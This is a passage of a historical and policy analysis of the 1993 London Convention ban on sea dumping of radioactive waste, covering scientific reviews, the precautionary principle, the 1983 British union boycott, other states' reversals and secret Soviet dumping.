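These papers match the 1985 requests fairly closely. The first concerns whether very small doses harm anyone, and the second concerns the missing comparison with land-based options, though it reviewed comparisons made by others. The parties had wanted to know the costs and risks of those options, and these depend heavily on the rock, groundwater and neighbours at a particular site.

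IGPRAD finished in the summer of 1993. On the legal and political side, it found growing awareness within countries and internationally that protecting the sea required new and more effective measures, citing the 1992 Rio conference as evidence. It also described a trend in international law over the previous twenty years. States had first restricted and controlled sea disposal of radioactive waste, then prohibited it region by region, and later begun to question whether a state could legitimately use the high seas and deep seabed for activities that might pollute them.

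Regional treaties support this account. After the Baltic and Mediterranean treaties of the 1970s, governments prohibited radioactive dumping in parts of the South Pacific in 1985, in the south-east Pacific in 1989 and in the Black Sea in 1992. None of these treaties covered the Atlantic site, so a government could sign one without giving up the main dumping ground. The trend is good evidence of what governments were willing to agree to, but not of how dangerous the waste was.

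Sjoblom and Linsley write that the scientific group had difficulties throughout its work, largely because many participants held "entrenched positions", and that it stated its conclusions ambiguously. When the Consultative Meeting discussed the group's report in November 1993, parties on both sides cited it.

Governments on either side could cite the panel's report without misquoting it. Those that wanted a ban could cite the legal group's conclusions, which pointed towards prohibition, while those that wanted to keep the option of dumping open could point out that the technical evidence did not show serious harm. The scientific conclusions were unclear enough to support either position. After seven years of work, the parties had a report that set out options without choosing among them and did not commit any party to one.

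The two IAEA authors were less ambiguous. They judged that none of the technical evidence presented to the group in those seven years indicated that "properly conducted" sea disposal had caused, or would cause, any significant radiological impact. They were referring to solid low-level waste dumped according to the agency's recommendations.

Their judgement calls for some caution because they worked for the agency that had written the group's main papers, and the ban ended most of the agency's duties under the treaty, leaving it only the task of defining exempt trace levels. But the judgement is probably right. Several of the governments that wanted a ban had experienced radiation laboratories of their own, and they had seven years and a strong incentive to produce evidence of significant harm.

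The qualifications matter more than the authors' employer, because their judgement covers only dumping that follows the rules, and the largest dumper had not followed them. After joining the treaty in 1976, the Soviet Union secretly went on dumping in zones the IAEA had not approved and at shallower depths than it recommended. A government deciding whether to permit dumping had to consider how people would actually do it, including those who lied about it. Under a complete ban, any ship caught dumping radioactive waste is in breach, and nobody has to find out what is in the drums. This is a reasonable argument for a ban even if the estimated risk from the British and Belgian drums is very low.

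### Precaution

While IGPRAD was still working, the parties changed how they would treat uncertain evidence. At their Fourteenth Consultative Meeting in November 1991, they adopted resolution LDC.44(14), on a precautionary approach. They agreed to take preventive measures when there is reason to believe that something introduced into the sea is likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence linking the discharge to its effects.

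The precautionary approach that the parties agreed in 1991, in resolution LDC.44(14), lowered the standard of proof, meaning how much evidence opponents of dumping had to bring. Britain could no longer answer every proposal by observing that nobody had conclusively demonstrated harm. People often describe the approach as reversing the burden of proof, but opponents still had to give a reason to believe that harm was likely and could not simply demand proof of safety.

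It is debatable whether low-level waste met even this lower standard. Harm to any one individual was extremely unlikely, so the precautionary approach did not apply if risk was judged person by person. But the Expert Panel's own estimate implied that some deaths were likely across the world's population over 10,000 years, which was clearly a reason to believe the waste would cause harm. The parties had faced the same ambiguity in 1985, and the new resolution did not remove it.

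In June 1992, the governments at Rio took up the precautionary approach in Agenda 21's chapter on radioactive waste. They encouraged the parties to finish their studies on a ban and asked them to take the approach into account, so as to reach a well-informed and timely decision.

The same chapter contains a more careful rule for waste near the sea. Governments should not allow it to be stored or disposed of there unless they determine that scientific evidence shows "no unacceptable risk" to people and the sea. Here the burden of proof falls on the state with the waste, as Ireland and Saint Lucia had wanted, and a state could meet the standard. The government concerned decides what risk is acceptable.

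The parties treated radioactive and industrial waste alike in this respect. They cited LDC.44(14) in the 1993 ban, and they also recalled it when they phased out industrial waste dumping, according to the text in a treaty compendium of the Marine Mammal Commission, a United States government agency. In 1990 they had agreed to end industrial waste dumping by the end of 1995, and by 1993 several of them had done so. Britain supported the industrial ban, so it had evidently accepted precaution as a basis for amending the annexes. Its remaining objection was to applying precaution to radioactive waste.

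In 1994 the United Nations Commission on Sustainable Development, which followed up the Rio agreements, endorsed turning the moratorium into a ban. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on United Nations talks, described the commission's text on radioactive waste as the least controversial of its texts on individual sectors. The delegates agreed on every point after quick readings.

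### Whether science lost

The parties had to decide several separate questions. The ban is sometimes described as a defeat for science, in which politicians prohibited a practice that experts had found to pose negligible risk. That description is partly true, but it combines those questions into one.

The majority did not overturn scientists' estimates of the size of the risk. It did not need to, because after the rebuttal of Nauru's paper the coalition's case relied much more on uncertainty and consent.

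Whether a risk of a given size is acceptable depends on what people get in return, what the alternatives are and how much they mind being exposed. Two governments can agree on the panel's estimate of about one case per decade and disagree about whether that risk is acceptable, without either making a scientific mistake. The panel had not judged acceptability, so the parties had no expert finding on it to reject.

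The third issue was who may impose a risk on others. A patient may accept a large dose of radiation from an X-ray but object to a tiny one from a neighbour's rubbish, and telling her that the second dose is smaller does not answer her objection. Ireland made this kind of complaint about the Atlantic, as did Kiribati about the Pacific.

So far this favours the majority. But the treaty limited the grounds on which the parties could amend the annexes, and the argument that they evaded its scientific condition is serious.

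Article XV was part of the bargain under which states joined. It allowed two thirds of those present to change the lists, but in exchange it required a scientific or technical basis for any change. This protected a minority from losing a lawful activity because the majority disliked it. A resolution could not remove that protection, so the majority's acceptance in 1985 that social factors might outweigh scientific ones did not change Article XV for the six governments that voted against.

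The evidence had also hardly changed between 1985 and 1993. The one notable change in radiation science came in 1990, when the International Commission on Radiological Protection sharply raised its estimate of cancer risk per sievert, but the higher estimate applied equally to waste buried on land. The politics had changed substantially, with a Rio agreement, a trend in regional treaties and a resolution on precaution. If those were enough to satisfy Article XV, almost any popular proposal would probably satisfy it.

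The missing comparison is a further problem. The Expert Panel had said that social factors could outweigh scientific ones in a comparison between options. The parties asked for that comparison but received a review of older reports. They then relied on the panel's remark to ban one of the options for all countries, although the comparison had not been made.

The majority's best reply is that it had the considerations Article XV requires. These were an official estimate of expected deaths, the Expanded Panel's formal acknowledgement that the information was deficient, and eight years of further study. The article does not require the science to be decisive, or bar a government from weighing other things alongside it. It also leaves the judgement to the parties. IMO's *Resolution LC.51(16)* (1993) opens by recalling Articles I and II, which require the parties to promote the control of all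 sources of marine pollution and harmonise their policies against it. Britain's strict reading of the scientific condition would make those duties very hard to carry out whenever the evidence is incomplete.

This reply is enough to make the amendment lawful on a fair reading of the words. It does not show that science decided the matter in the way the drafters of Article XV apparently expected. The scientific considerations present in 1993 had also been present in 1985, and they led to a ban only because most governments had come to share a judgement about consent and precaution. Britain was right that the condition had become weak. It was less convincing when it treated the low dose estimates as also settling whether Ireland or Kiribati had to put up with the waste.

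## Why the dumping states stopped and accepted a ban

In April 1983 Buchanan-Smith assured Parliament that "no such moratorium is in force" (Hansard). He was making a legal point, but his government also meant to go on dumping, and by July it had licensed that summer's operation. Yet Britain dumped nothing in 1983. In October 1984 ministers confirmed that no British waste had gone into the Atlantic since 1982 (Hansard 1984), and none has gone there since. By May 1989 the government's wording had changed, and the defence minister Tim Sainsbury told Parliament that "a non-binding moratorium has been in place since 1983" (Hansard 1989).

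The law was the same on both dates. Events inside Britain mostly explain the halt, beginning with the actions of the workers who would have had to move the waste.

### The boycott of 1983

In his 1992 thesis, *Radwaste Disposal and the Global Ocean Dumping Convention*, the political scientist Lasse Ringius writes that Britain planned to dump 3,500 tonnes of waste in 1983, containing about 151,500 curies (roughly 5,600 TBq). That was almost 50% more radioactivity than Britain had dumped the year before.

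Ministers defended the plan well into the summer. On 18 July John MacGregor, for the agriculture ministry, said he saw "no scientific justification for withdrawing the licence", according to Hansard (1983). Ten days later his colleague William Waldegrave told Parliament that experts had recently backed British practice twice. In May a group that the NEA convened at Spain's request had confirmed that the agency's 1980 review of the site was still valid, and in June the government's advisory committee on radioactive waste had found no evidence of harm. Hansard reports that Waldegrave also spoke of a national interest in ensuring that "difficulties are overcome", though by then the main difficulty was the seamen's union's refusal to let its members sail.

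Greenpeace, an environmental campaign group, had been trying to stop the Atlantic dumping since 1978. Its crews followed the ships to the site and steered inflatable boats under the platforms from which sailors rolled the drums. The protests got a lot of press coverage, but the ships kept dumping, and the amount of radioactivity they dumped peaked in 1980.

In the August 1982 confrontation, two drums struck a Greenpeace dinghy. Nobody was hurt, but the operators suspended work for 24 hours. Local politicians from Galicia had come out on two trawlers and appealed to the dumping ship's captain by loudspeaker. He resumed dumping, then stopped for good. The European Parliament afterwards urged the European Commission to use whatever procedures it had to end the dumping.

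After the February 1983 vote, Greenpeace approached the National Union of Seamen, which passed a resolution against dumping in March. Ringius says the union did so mainly because its members worried about their safety when handling the waste. In April the train drivers, the railwaymen and the Transport and General Workers' Union agreed, at a meeting Greenpeace organised, to join the attempt to stop the dumping. In June the seamen announced that they would not handle the waste.

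Britain, Belgium and Switzerland had jointly chartered a ship for the summer. Its crew could drop drums of waste through a hole in the hull, out of reach of any dinghy, and the press called it "Greenpeace-proof". The seamen refused to crew it. The transport workers' and train drivers' unions told their members not to move the waste on land, and unions in Belgium and Switzerland adopted their own boycotts.

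The unions expected the government to call in the armed forces, and protesters in Spain were preparing a fleet of small boats to meet the ship at the site. At the end of August the British government gave up its plans for the year, as did the Belgian and Swiss governments.

Refusing to handle the waste was a much easier way to stop the dumping than chasing ships across the Atlantic. The drums had to pass through a few groups of unionised workers, and any one group could halt the shipment. The NEA scheme had concentrated dumping at one site to improve supervision, and the three countries still using it shared one ship, so a refusal in Britain also stranded the Belgian and Swiss waste.

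In September the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most British unions, backed the seamen by 7.15 million votes to 2.76 million. (Each union cast votes according to the size of its membership.) The motion condemned using the oceans as a nuclear dump, and the congress urged the government to comply with the February meeting's decision. MacGregor had told Parliament in July that this decision was "against the spirit of the convention".

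### The reviews and the decision on drums

The government did not announce its own halt until April 1984, fourteen months after the vote. Patrick Jenkin, the environment secretary, told Parliament that he and the TUC had agreed on an independent review of the scientific evidence, and that ministers would authorise no sea dumping until it was complete. The TUC had just supported a boycott, and the review it jointly sponsored would examine whether that boycott was justified. Under the terms of reference, Fred Holliday's team would report to two ministers and to the TUC (Hansard 1984).

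The membership reflected this, so neither side could easily dismiss what the four members agreed on. Holliday was a marine biologist who had chaired the government's conservation agency. The other three were the editor of the *Marine Pollution Bulletin*, a member of the government's waste advisory committee, and Peter Taylor, who directed the Political Ecology Research Group.

Official statements from this period attribute the halt to the British review and hardly mention the international request. A monitoring report from Cefas, the British fisheries science agency, says no disposal took place in 1984 while the review was in progress. In May 1984, MacGregor gave the same reason in an answer printed in Hansard (1984), though he also said that Britain was "playing a full part" in the scientific review under the London Convention.

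In December 1984 the British government accepted the team's advice not to resume dumping until the international reviews were complete, which the parties expected by September 1985. It also agreed to compare all the ways of storing or disposing of low- and intermediate-level waste on land and at sea, according to Hansard (1984). The aim was to find the "best practicable environmental option" for each type of waste, which in British policy meant the one that did the least damage to the environment as a whole at an acceptable cost.

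The TUC remained involved in this second study. Waldegrave told Parliament in April 1985 that his department would keep the TUC informed and hold discussions with it. At the TUC's suggestion, he had also invited Holliday's team to comment on the plans and draft results (Hansard, 1985). The department published the assessment in 1986, a year later than promised, and Britain cited it in its answers to the treaty's questionnaire on nuclear matters (Hansard, 1987).

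Sea dumping does not seem to have come out worse in the comparison. In *Sea dumping of radioactive waste banned*, his Independent report on the 1993 vote, Wilkie (1993) wrote that British studies had found deep-sea dumping might be the best option for some categories of low- and intermediate-level waste. He does not name the studies, but the 1986 assessment was presumably among them.

In May 1988 Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, nevertheless announced that Britain would not resume dumping drummed waste at sea. The drums prepared for the 1983 operation would go instead to a deep repository on land, which did not exist but which Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste company, had been asked to develop. Parkinson added that the government remained "in no doubt that sea disposal makes good sense for some categories of waste" and would keep the option open for large items from dismantled nuclear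 plant (Hansard, 1988).

Ministers still defended dumping in principle, but they never published a reason for giving up dumping drums of waste. The unions had restated their opposition just before the September 1985 meeting, and the International Transport Workers' Federation was backing a worldwide refusal. Any attempt to resume would have started with another search for a crew. Large items were different, because a few tugs could tow an old submarine or a barge out to sea without thousands of drums passing through the railways and docks.

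### Submarines, boilers and a 15-year clause

Britain still had to dispose of *Dreadnought*, its first nuclear-powered submarine, which the Royal Navy had retired in 1980. According to Hansard (1988), the defence ministry's options for the submarine's reactor machinery in May 1988 included sinking the whole vessel, burying the reactor compartment on land, and cutting up the plant for storage.

According to National Archives papers reported in 2018 by The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, the ministry first planned to sink *Dreadnought* in international waters in the north-east Atlantic, but dropped the idea because the United States and other countries opposed it. An internal report of October 1988 warned that "Britain would be isolated internationally". These papers are better evidence of the suspension's effect than ministers' public statements, because the officials were not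 writing for the public. The American opposition is odd, given that the United States had voted against both resolutions, but Congress had by then closed off sea disposal to the US Navy.

To get round the problem, the ministry surveyed six sites off north-west Scotland in 1989 for the "seabed storage" of 22 submarines for up to 60 years. The sites were within sight of land and outside international waters. One official wrote that the "pious hope" must be that everyone would forget about the submarines. The plan was quietly dropped, and Ringius cites press reports from April 1989 that ministers had rejected the navy's wish to scuttle its old submarines.

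In 1992, twelve governments were negotiating a replacement for two older treaties on pollution in the north-east Atlantic, neither of which had ended radioactive dumping there. Only Britain and France resisted an outright ban, and The Independent's *UK rejects ban on sea dumping of nuclear waste* pointed out that they were also the only two of the twelve with nuclear-powered submarines. The newspaper reported that the likely compromise was a ban from which Britain could opt out after an agreed period.

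The governments settled on 15 years. Wilkie lists Belgium as well as Britain and France among the countries committed not to resume dumping before that period ended. The clause barely constrained Britain, which had no plans to dump anything soon, and it left a later government a legal way to resume. It also removed Britain's best reason to object to a worldwide ban, because objecting would not have let it dump in the Atlantic any earlier.

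Britain nevertheless asked for the same 15-year exit at the Consultative Meeting of November 1993. Its main concern was the steam generators, or boilers, of its oldest nuclear power stations, which were due to close over the following 15 years. Most stations stood on the coast, and towing the boilers out on barges would have been far cheaper than cutting them up for burial. A British official told Wilkie that it would be "irresponsible to foreclose that option" when the alternatives might do more damage. On 1 November, a week before the meeting, the government told Parliament that it had still not ruled out sea disposal for such items, according to Hansard (1993).

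The other parties refused, and Britain abstained. It could still have objected, but Wilkie thought this would make Britain unpopular for no immediate gain and weaken its argument at the International Whaling Commission that Japan should respect limits it disliked. On 30 November ministers were still "considering our position" (Hansard, 1993). In early 1994 Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that Britain and China had accepted the ban, after Belgium and France. The report confuses the ban with the adoption of the treaty itself, but there is no obvious reason to doubt its account of the British decision.

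### The other practising states

The Dutch government stopped first, before any international vote. It suspended dumping in September 1982, within a month of the collision at sea. An environment ministry spokesman said the ministry still considered the method safe, but "our society does not want ocean-dumping". For two years the authorities had needed the police to get the waste past protesters to the ships. But at the February 1983 meeting, the Dutch delegation said it might have to dump that summer because it could not find enough room on land, and it voted against Spain's motion.

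Belgium and Switzerland took longer to give up dumping. Demonstrators had damaged the bridge of a dumping ship at Zeebrugge in 1980, and in 1982 the mayor of Bruges tried to stop waste from crossing his territory, but the Belgian government overruled him. The Swiss delegation said after the 1983 vote that it did not feel bound by it. Both countries then lost the use of their dumping ship.

In the United States, Congress intervened. From 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency was revising its rules to allow the dumping of thousands of tons of contaminated soil from the wartime atomic bomb project, along with more than 100 old submarines. Ringius puts the radioactivity of each submarine at more than 50,000 curies (1,850 TBq), so 100 of them would have added at least 185,000 TBq, more than twice what all countries combined have dumped. The navy estimated that land burial would cost well over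 $100 million and sea disposal less than $10 million.

The Oceanic Society, an environmental group, coordinated the opposition of some 25 organisations, and fishermen and coastal businesses joined in. Congress passed a two-year halt in December 1982 despite President Ronald Reagan's objections, after its sponsors attached it to a petrol tax he wanted. Once the halt ended, each permit would fail unless Congress approved it within 30 days. In 1984 the navy chose to bury the reactor compartments on government land.

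When American diplomats voted against the suspension in February 1983, a similar one had been law in the United States for about two months, so they were defending an option that Congress had practically closed. According to Ringius, the administration disliked the law, the navy wanted to keep the option, and American marine scientists generally opposed an unconditional ban.

Japan's plan to dump waste in the Pacific had stalled before the first vote. The country faced pressure from its own fishermen and from Pacific islands. In 1980 some of the fishermen threatened to block the dumping with their boats, and the Northern Marianas reportedly threatened to close their fishing zone to Japanese vessels.

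### The reversals of 1993

The United States and Japan both changed sides in the weeks before the November meeting. The White House (1993) announced that President Bill Clinton's administration would support a ban on dumping low-level waste, and called this a departure from its predecessors' policy. It said that nuclear powers had a special responsibility to lead on sensitive ocean questions, and that the United States had no plans to dump such waste. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the administration called the decision "a prudent measure" and would ask for scientific studies of dumping to continue.

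The American change was smaller than it looked, because a new president was bringing foreign policy into line with what the country was already doing. Congress had imposed its restrictions ten years earlier, and the navy had been burying its reactors on land for most of that time.

Japan reversed its position more suddenly. It had assured its neighbours for more than a decade that such dumping was harmless. In October 1993 Greenpeace filmed the Russian navy dumping liquid waste in the Sea of Japan, and Japanese television broadcast the pictures. Greenpeace says that by the time its ship docked in Japan, Morihiro Hosokawa's government had announced that it would stop advocating sea disposal and support the amendment.

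A group of parties led by Denmark had proposed the amendment in 1992, and most governments already favoured it when the film appeared. The film probably changed Japan's vote and hardened the mood of the meeting. Greenpeace's short history of its own campaign, *1993* (2011), goes further and credits the film with bringing countries together to agree to the ban.

### Four explanations

International relations scholars have several standard theories of why governments accept rules they dislike, and Ringius tested most of them on this case. Each theory implies a different answer about who should have acted first.

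| Explanation | Why the practising states gave way | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The strongest state wanted the ban | The United States changes sides and the others follow |
| Interest | Dumping had stopped being worth much | States stop once they have an affordable site on land, and resist for waste that is costly to put there |
| Expert knowledge | An epistemic community, a network of experts with shared knowledge, persuaded them | Scientists find serious harm, and the governments closest to them lead |
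| Public ideas | Campaigners and small states changed what people would accept | Opinion shifts first, and governments stop where campaigners can make dumping costly at home |

National power is a poor explanation for the halt in dumping. The United States opposed the suspension in 1983 and 1985, lost both times, and changed its position only eleven years after the Atlantic dumping had ended. Power explains the ban somewhat better, but the two-thirds majority had nine votes to spare, so the amendment would have passed even if the United States and Japan had both voted against it. Their reversal mattered more after the vote, because it bound two rich countries that might have objected and deprived Britain of its most useful allies. On the first day of the meeting, The Independent described Britain as alone in opposing the ban, but three other nuclear powers eventually joined it in abstaining.

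Self-interest explains rather more. Britain gave up the option of dumping drums of waste at sea in 1988 but fought to keep it for boilers until 1993, as one would expect given that boilers cost more to dispose of on land. The two states still holding out in 1992, Britain and France, were the only two in western Europe with nuclear submarines. The states that had dumped waste also had less to lose from a ban than the dispute suggests. By 1993 none of the western ones had dumped any for eleven years, and all of them had found somewhere else to keep it.

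The availability of alternatives explains the timing poorly. Britain stopped dumping in 1983 even though it had prepared the waste, chartered the ship and had no repository. The Dutch government suspended dumping and then told the other parties that it might run out of space. The US Navy gave up sea disposal even though it estimated that this option was more than ten times cheaper. In each case, pressure ruled out sea disposal before the government had worked out what to do with the waste.

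Non-dumping states also had economic interests at stake. In 1980 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a sablefish swimming near waste drums off San Francisco, and Japanese buyers cancelled all their orders for the species, including fish caught elsewhere. Spanish fishermen repeatedly lost sales after dumping operations in the Atlantic. These losses help explain why Spain led the campaign even though it had no permanent repository of its own.

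Expert advice is the weakest explanation for the ban. Radiation and marine scientists mostly thought the risk was very small, and the governments that pressed hardest for a ban did so despite that view. In Denmark, environment agency officials wrote the national policy without consulting Danish scientists, who shared their foreign colleagues' view of the risk. Two of the officials later joined Greenpeace. In Britain, the dumping ship still had no crew after the findings of May and June 1983 favoured dumping.

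Experts did affect the outcome in another way. Holliday's team gave the government a respectable reason to wait, and the 1985 Expert Panel left the decision to politicians by declining to say whether the risk was acceptable. If scientists had said outright that the dumping was acceptable, the majority's position would have been much harder to defend.

### Ringius's account and its weak points

In *Radioactive Waste Disposal at Sea* (2001), Ringius argues that the accepted view of the sea changed. Many people had once thought the deep ocean was a safe place for a certain amount of waste, but by the 1980s they saw dumping there as wrong in itself. Ringius calls such views public ideas, which he defines as widely accepted ideas about the nature of a problem and the best way to solve it. He quotes a leading article in The Times from February 1983 that called it "in principle a bad idea" to put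 dangerous things where nobody can keep an eye on them.

Ringius borrows his explanation of the mechanism from James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist who studied regulation. When a rule would burden a small group heavily and benefit everybody else slightly, the small group usually wins, because its members organise and the public does not. Wilson thought that a skilled campaigner could overcome this by exploiting a scandal, putting opponents on the defensive and linking the rule to values that most people share. The 1982 incident, when drums hit the dinghy, fits this description well. In *Environmental NGOs and Regime Change* (1997), Ringius credits Greenpeace with mobilising opinion, building coalitions across borders, monitoring governments and arguing for precaution, and calls its part decisive.

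The Dutch suspension strongly supports his argument, since the ministry cited public feeling while also saying that dumping was safe, and so does the American law. The British evidence is more mixed. The boycott worked because a few unions controlled the means of transport, and the seamen acted largely out of concern for their own safety. They might have stopped the ship even if most of the public had not cared. Public opinion probably mattered more in deterring ministers from sending in the armed forces, but no document shows why the ministers held back.

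The regional bans complicate the explanation that credits Greenpeace, because the Baltic and Mediterranean treaties of the 1970s predate the group's Atlantic campaign. Ringius also describes earlier opposition. In 1960 protests obstructed a French plan to dump in the Mediterranean, and after an outcry the American atomic energy authority stopped issuing new licences for dumping at sea. The idea that radioactive waste did not belong in the sea therefore existed long before 1978, though Greenpeace made it harder to ignore.

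The order in which the seas were closed to dumping also points to national interest, because the early regional bans did not cover the Atlantic site. The South Pacific followed in August 1985 with the Treaty of Rarotonga, which eight governments signed on the anniversary of the Hiroshima bomb. They agreed not to dump in the zone, to prevent others from dumping in their territorial waters, and not to help anyone who did. They could not bind Japan on the high seas. Australia, Kiribati and New Zealand signed the treaty, and all three voted for the open-ended suspension about seven weeks later. No regional treaty covered the site where Britain had dumped most of its waste until 1992, and that treaty included the 15-year clause. Public ideas can explain why the bans spread to more seas, but national interest is needed to explain why the north-east Atlantic ban came so late and with an exit clause.

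His evidence for a change in international opinion is also limited, because much of it consists of protests, newspaper comment and remarks by officials. These show that the opposition was loud, but they are weaker evidence of how many people shared it. He also overrated campaigners' power to police the sea. The Soviet Union had been dumping radioactive waste undetected for years, yet he wrote in the thesis that nobody had done so since 1983, and several people he interviewed thought a ship that broke the suspension would be fairly easy to detect.

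Ringius's later position fits the record better than the earlier one. In the 1997 article, Ringius described Greenpeace's influence as independent of state interests, but in the 2001 book, Ringius wrote that ideas alone cannot explain the change and that scholars should study ideas and interests together.

Ringius also disagreed with Judith Spiller and Cynthia Hayden, who attributed the suspension to declining trust in scientific prediction and to the arrival of more member states opposed to dumping. He replied that opponents had been pushed into talking about uncertainty because the treaty set a scientific condition for amendments. He quoted a British radiation official who thought that most objectors accepted the risk was very low, and that people who live from the sea do not want anything put into it. This is a good answer to the claim about declining trust, but the claim about new member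 states still stands, since most of the growth in the majority between 1983 and 1985 came from governments that had not voted before.

### What the majority vote contributed

The 1983 resolution did not by itself stop the dumping states. Although 19 other governments had asked them to stop, Britain issued its licence after the vote, Switzerland prepared its waste, and France made plans to join the 1984 operation. The Netherlands, the United States and Japan had already stepped back under pressure that predated the resolution.

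The vote allowed the unions to present the government as out of step with an international decision, when the seamen would otherwise have looked like workers defying a lawful government policy. Jim Slater, the seamen's general secretary, wrote to The Times that three unions had protected "Britain's good name in the international maritime community". It is hard to tell whether the boycott would have happened without the vote. The unions already feared for their members' safety, and Greenpeace would probably have looked for allies in the ports sooner or later. But a strike over safety can be settled with better protective equipment and more pay, whereas the unions could demand compliance with the international decision for as long as it stood.

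Timing also contributed. Britain had promised Parliament only that it would wait for reviews due by September 1985. That month the majority replaced the completed review with a longer list of studies. Britain was no longer bound by its promise, but resuming then would have meant dumping just after 25 governments had asked it not to, before it had finished its own comparison of options and while the unions were still opposed.

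The third contribution was to make each later attempt more embarrassing than the last. Ringius argues in *Regime lessons from ocean dumping of radioactive waste* (1994) that the treaty supplied standards by which other governments, campaigners and the public could judge a country's policy, which made ignoring those standards more politically damaging. The defence ministry's fear of isolation in 1988 supports his argument.

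Britain and its allies could have responded by leaving the treaty. In September 1985 the British delegation told the meeting that the majority's tactics had brought some parties close to reconsidering their participation, and the press reported this as a threat to withdraw. Leaving would have done them little harm abroad, because the nuclear states could have continued to cooperate through the NEA and the IAEA. Ringius thinks the harm at home might have outweighed the benefit. That seems likely for Britain, since leaving would not have made the seamen any more willing to crew the ship.

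The Soviet Union is the closest available test of the vote's effect without domestic pressure. It abstained in 1983 and 1985 and faced the same request as Britain to suspend dumping. It had no independent seamen's union to refuse the work and no legislature that could hold up a permit, and it continued dumping until 1991.

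## Whether the ban held

The London Convention gives nobody the power to board a ship or inspect a naval base. Governments report their own dumping, and the other parties can check those reports only against what journalists, campaigners and scientists find. Those checks were enough for the western states, whose waste had to pass through public ports, and none of them has dumped any since 1982. The Soviet Union, however, loaded its ships in closed ports and did not report its dumping.

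### What Moscow left undeclared

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's four depositaries, the governments that received other states' ratifications. It had already been dumping radioactive waste for seventeen years when it became a party in 1976, and it continued afterwards.

Reactors accounted for nearly all of the radioactivity. Sjoblom and Linsley list six submarine reactors and the shielding assembly from an icebreaker's reactor, which were dumped in the Kara Sea with damaged fuel inside. The low-level waste contained much less radioactivity, with 588 TBq in solids and 764 TBq in liquids in the Arctic, and about 707 TBq in the north-west Pacific. The low-level total of some 2,060 TBq is slightly less than Belgium dumped openly in the Atlantic.

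Most of the high-level waste went into the sea before 1972, when the treaty did not yet exist. But in 1981 the Soviet navy sank *K-27*, a submarine with fuel in both of its reactors, in a fjord of Novaya Zemlya, the archipelago on the western edge of the Kara Sea. The water there is about 30 metres deep. The IAEA recommended at least 4,000 metres even for low-level waste, and Annex I prohibited the dumping of used fuel altogether. Article VII exempts naval vessels from the treaty, but it also obliges each government to make sure that its navy acts consistently with the treaty's purpose. Sinking a fuelled submarine in a shallow fjord seems hard to reconcile with that obligation.

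The Soviet government had ignored the treaty's one absolute rule on radioactive waste in 1981, so it was unlikely to heed a voluntary request two years later. The Soviet case is therefore weak evidence that a binding ban would have worked better than the moratorium.

In September 1991 Andrei Zolotkov, a radiation engineer with the icebreaker fleet who represented Murmansk in the Soviet parliament, revealed the secret Soviet dumping in the Arctic at a Greenpeace seminar in Moscow. In October 1992 President Boris Yeltsin set up a commission under his environmental adviser, Alexei Yablokov. In the spring of 1993 it published the sites, dates and quantities in the Yablokov report, the first official Russian account of the dumping. Even by the IAEA's later, lower figures, the Soviet Union had dumped about 46% of the radioactivity disposed of at sea worldwide, more than Britain had.

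Foreign scientists could hardly have found this out by themselves. The waste was detectable only near the containers, where Norwegian and Russian scientists who visited the fjords from 1992 found contaminated sediment. But foreign research ships had no access to Novaya Zemlya, a nuclear test site, until Moscow let them in.

### The risk from the Arctic sites

The IAEA ran the International Arctic Seas Assessment Project from 1993 to 1996 to estimate the risk from the Soviet waste and establish whether anyone needed to raise or cover it. The scientists used each reactor's operating history to work out what its fuel contained, which lowered the estimate of total radioactivity at the time of dumping to about 37,000 TBq. By 1994 radioactive decay had reduced it to about 4,700 TBq.

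They then modelled how the reactors would corrode and release what was left. In one scenario, a glacier would scour the fjords in about a thousand years and break the reactors open.

The project estimated that typical communities in the region would receive a future dose of less than 1 microsievert a year, about the same as Holliday's figure for the person most exposed to the Atlantic waste. But a hypothetical group of soldiers patrolling the shores of the fjords might receive up to 4 millisieverts a year, four times the limit for members of the public and twice the natural dose in Britain. The project concluded that the risk did not justify remedial work but that Russia should keep control over who used those shores.

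The distance between the waste and the people explains most of this gap. Deep water would have protected the hypothetical soldiers. The estimate supports the IAEA's rules on choosing a site, as well as the coalition's complaint that other governments could not tell whether a dumping state was following those rules. Sjoblom and Linsley had found no sign of significant harm from "properly conducted" dumping, and the Arctic result gives some idea of how much their finding depended on the dumping being done properly.

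### The Sea of Japan and the Russian objection

Russia inherited the Soviet fleet and its radioactive waste. The navy was retiring submarines quickly and had no plant in the Far East to clean the contaminated water from their reactors. The old tankers that stored this water were almost full. On 17 October 1993 a navy ship released about 900 tonnes of it into the Sea of Japan. The government cancelled a second release after Japan protested.

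Sjoblom and Linsley call the release "illicit" and say that reports of it inflamed the debate at the November meeting. "Illicit" is too strong a term legally, because neither the suspension nor Annex II prohibited dumping low-level waste. Russia's actions were harder to defend under the IAEA's advice on sites and depths.

The amount was also tiny. All of Russia's dumping in 1992 and 1993 came to 2.1 TBq by the IAEA's latest count, and Britain had dumped about 1,800 times as much in 1982 alone. The release had a political effect because it was filmed and because it came three and a half weeks before the vote, only months after Yablokov's commission had made the Soviet navy's past dumping public.

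Russia deposited its objection on 18 February 1994, two days before the deadline, according to the declarations printed with the treaty. It added that it would keep trying to prevent dumping from polluting the sea. As Sjoblom and Linsley explain, the old annexes stayed in force for Russia on this point, as did the IAEA's recommendations and its definition of high-level waste. Russia could therefore license the dumping of low-level waste as before, but still had no right to dump reactor fuel.

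Russia presented its objection as temporary. Down To Earth reported in early 1994 that Russia insisted it needed to keep dumping until 1996. Article XV allows temporary objections, because a party declares only that it cannot accept an amendment "at the time" and may replace its objection with an acceptance at any point.

### Paying for an alternative

Japan had more reason than any other country to want Russia to stop, and in 1994 it offered to pay for a treatment plant. By 1996 the two governments had agreed on a design for a floating plant, the *Landysh*, and given the contracts to a Japanese trading company, an American engineering firm and a Russian shipyard. The shipyard finished the barge in 1998, and it entered service in 2000 at the Zvezda yard near Vladivostok, where Russia dismantles its Pacific submarines.

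The plant filters the contaminated water, passes it through resins that capture radioactive atoms, and forces it through a fine membrane. Workers then mix the concentrated residue with cement and seal it in 200-litre drums for storage on land. The *Landysh* can treat about 7,000 cubic metres a year, more than seven times what the navy released in October 1993. In the Arctic, Norway and the United States helped Russia enlarge a treatment plant at Murmansk from 1,200 to 5,000 cubic metres a year.

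Russia accepted the ban in 2005. Nuclear Engineering International reported that all 81 parties to the treaty had by then formally promised to stop dumping radioactive waste at sea.

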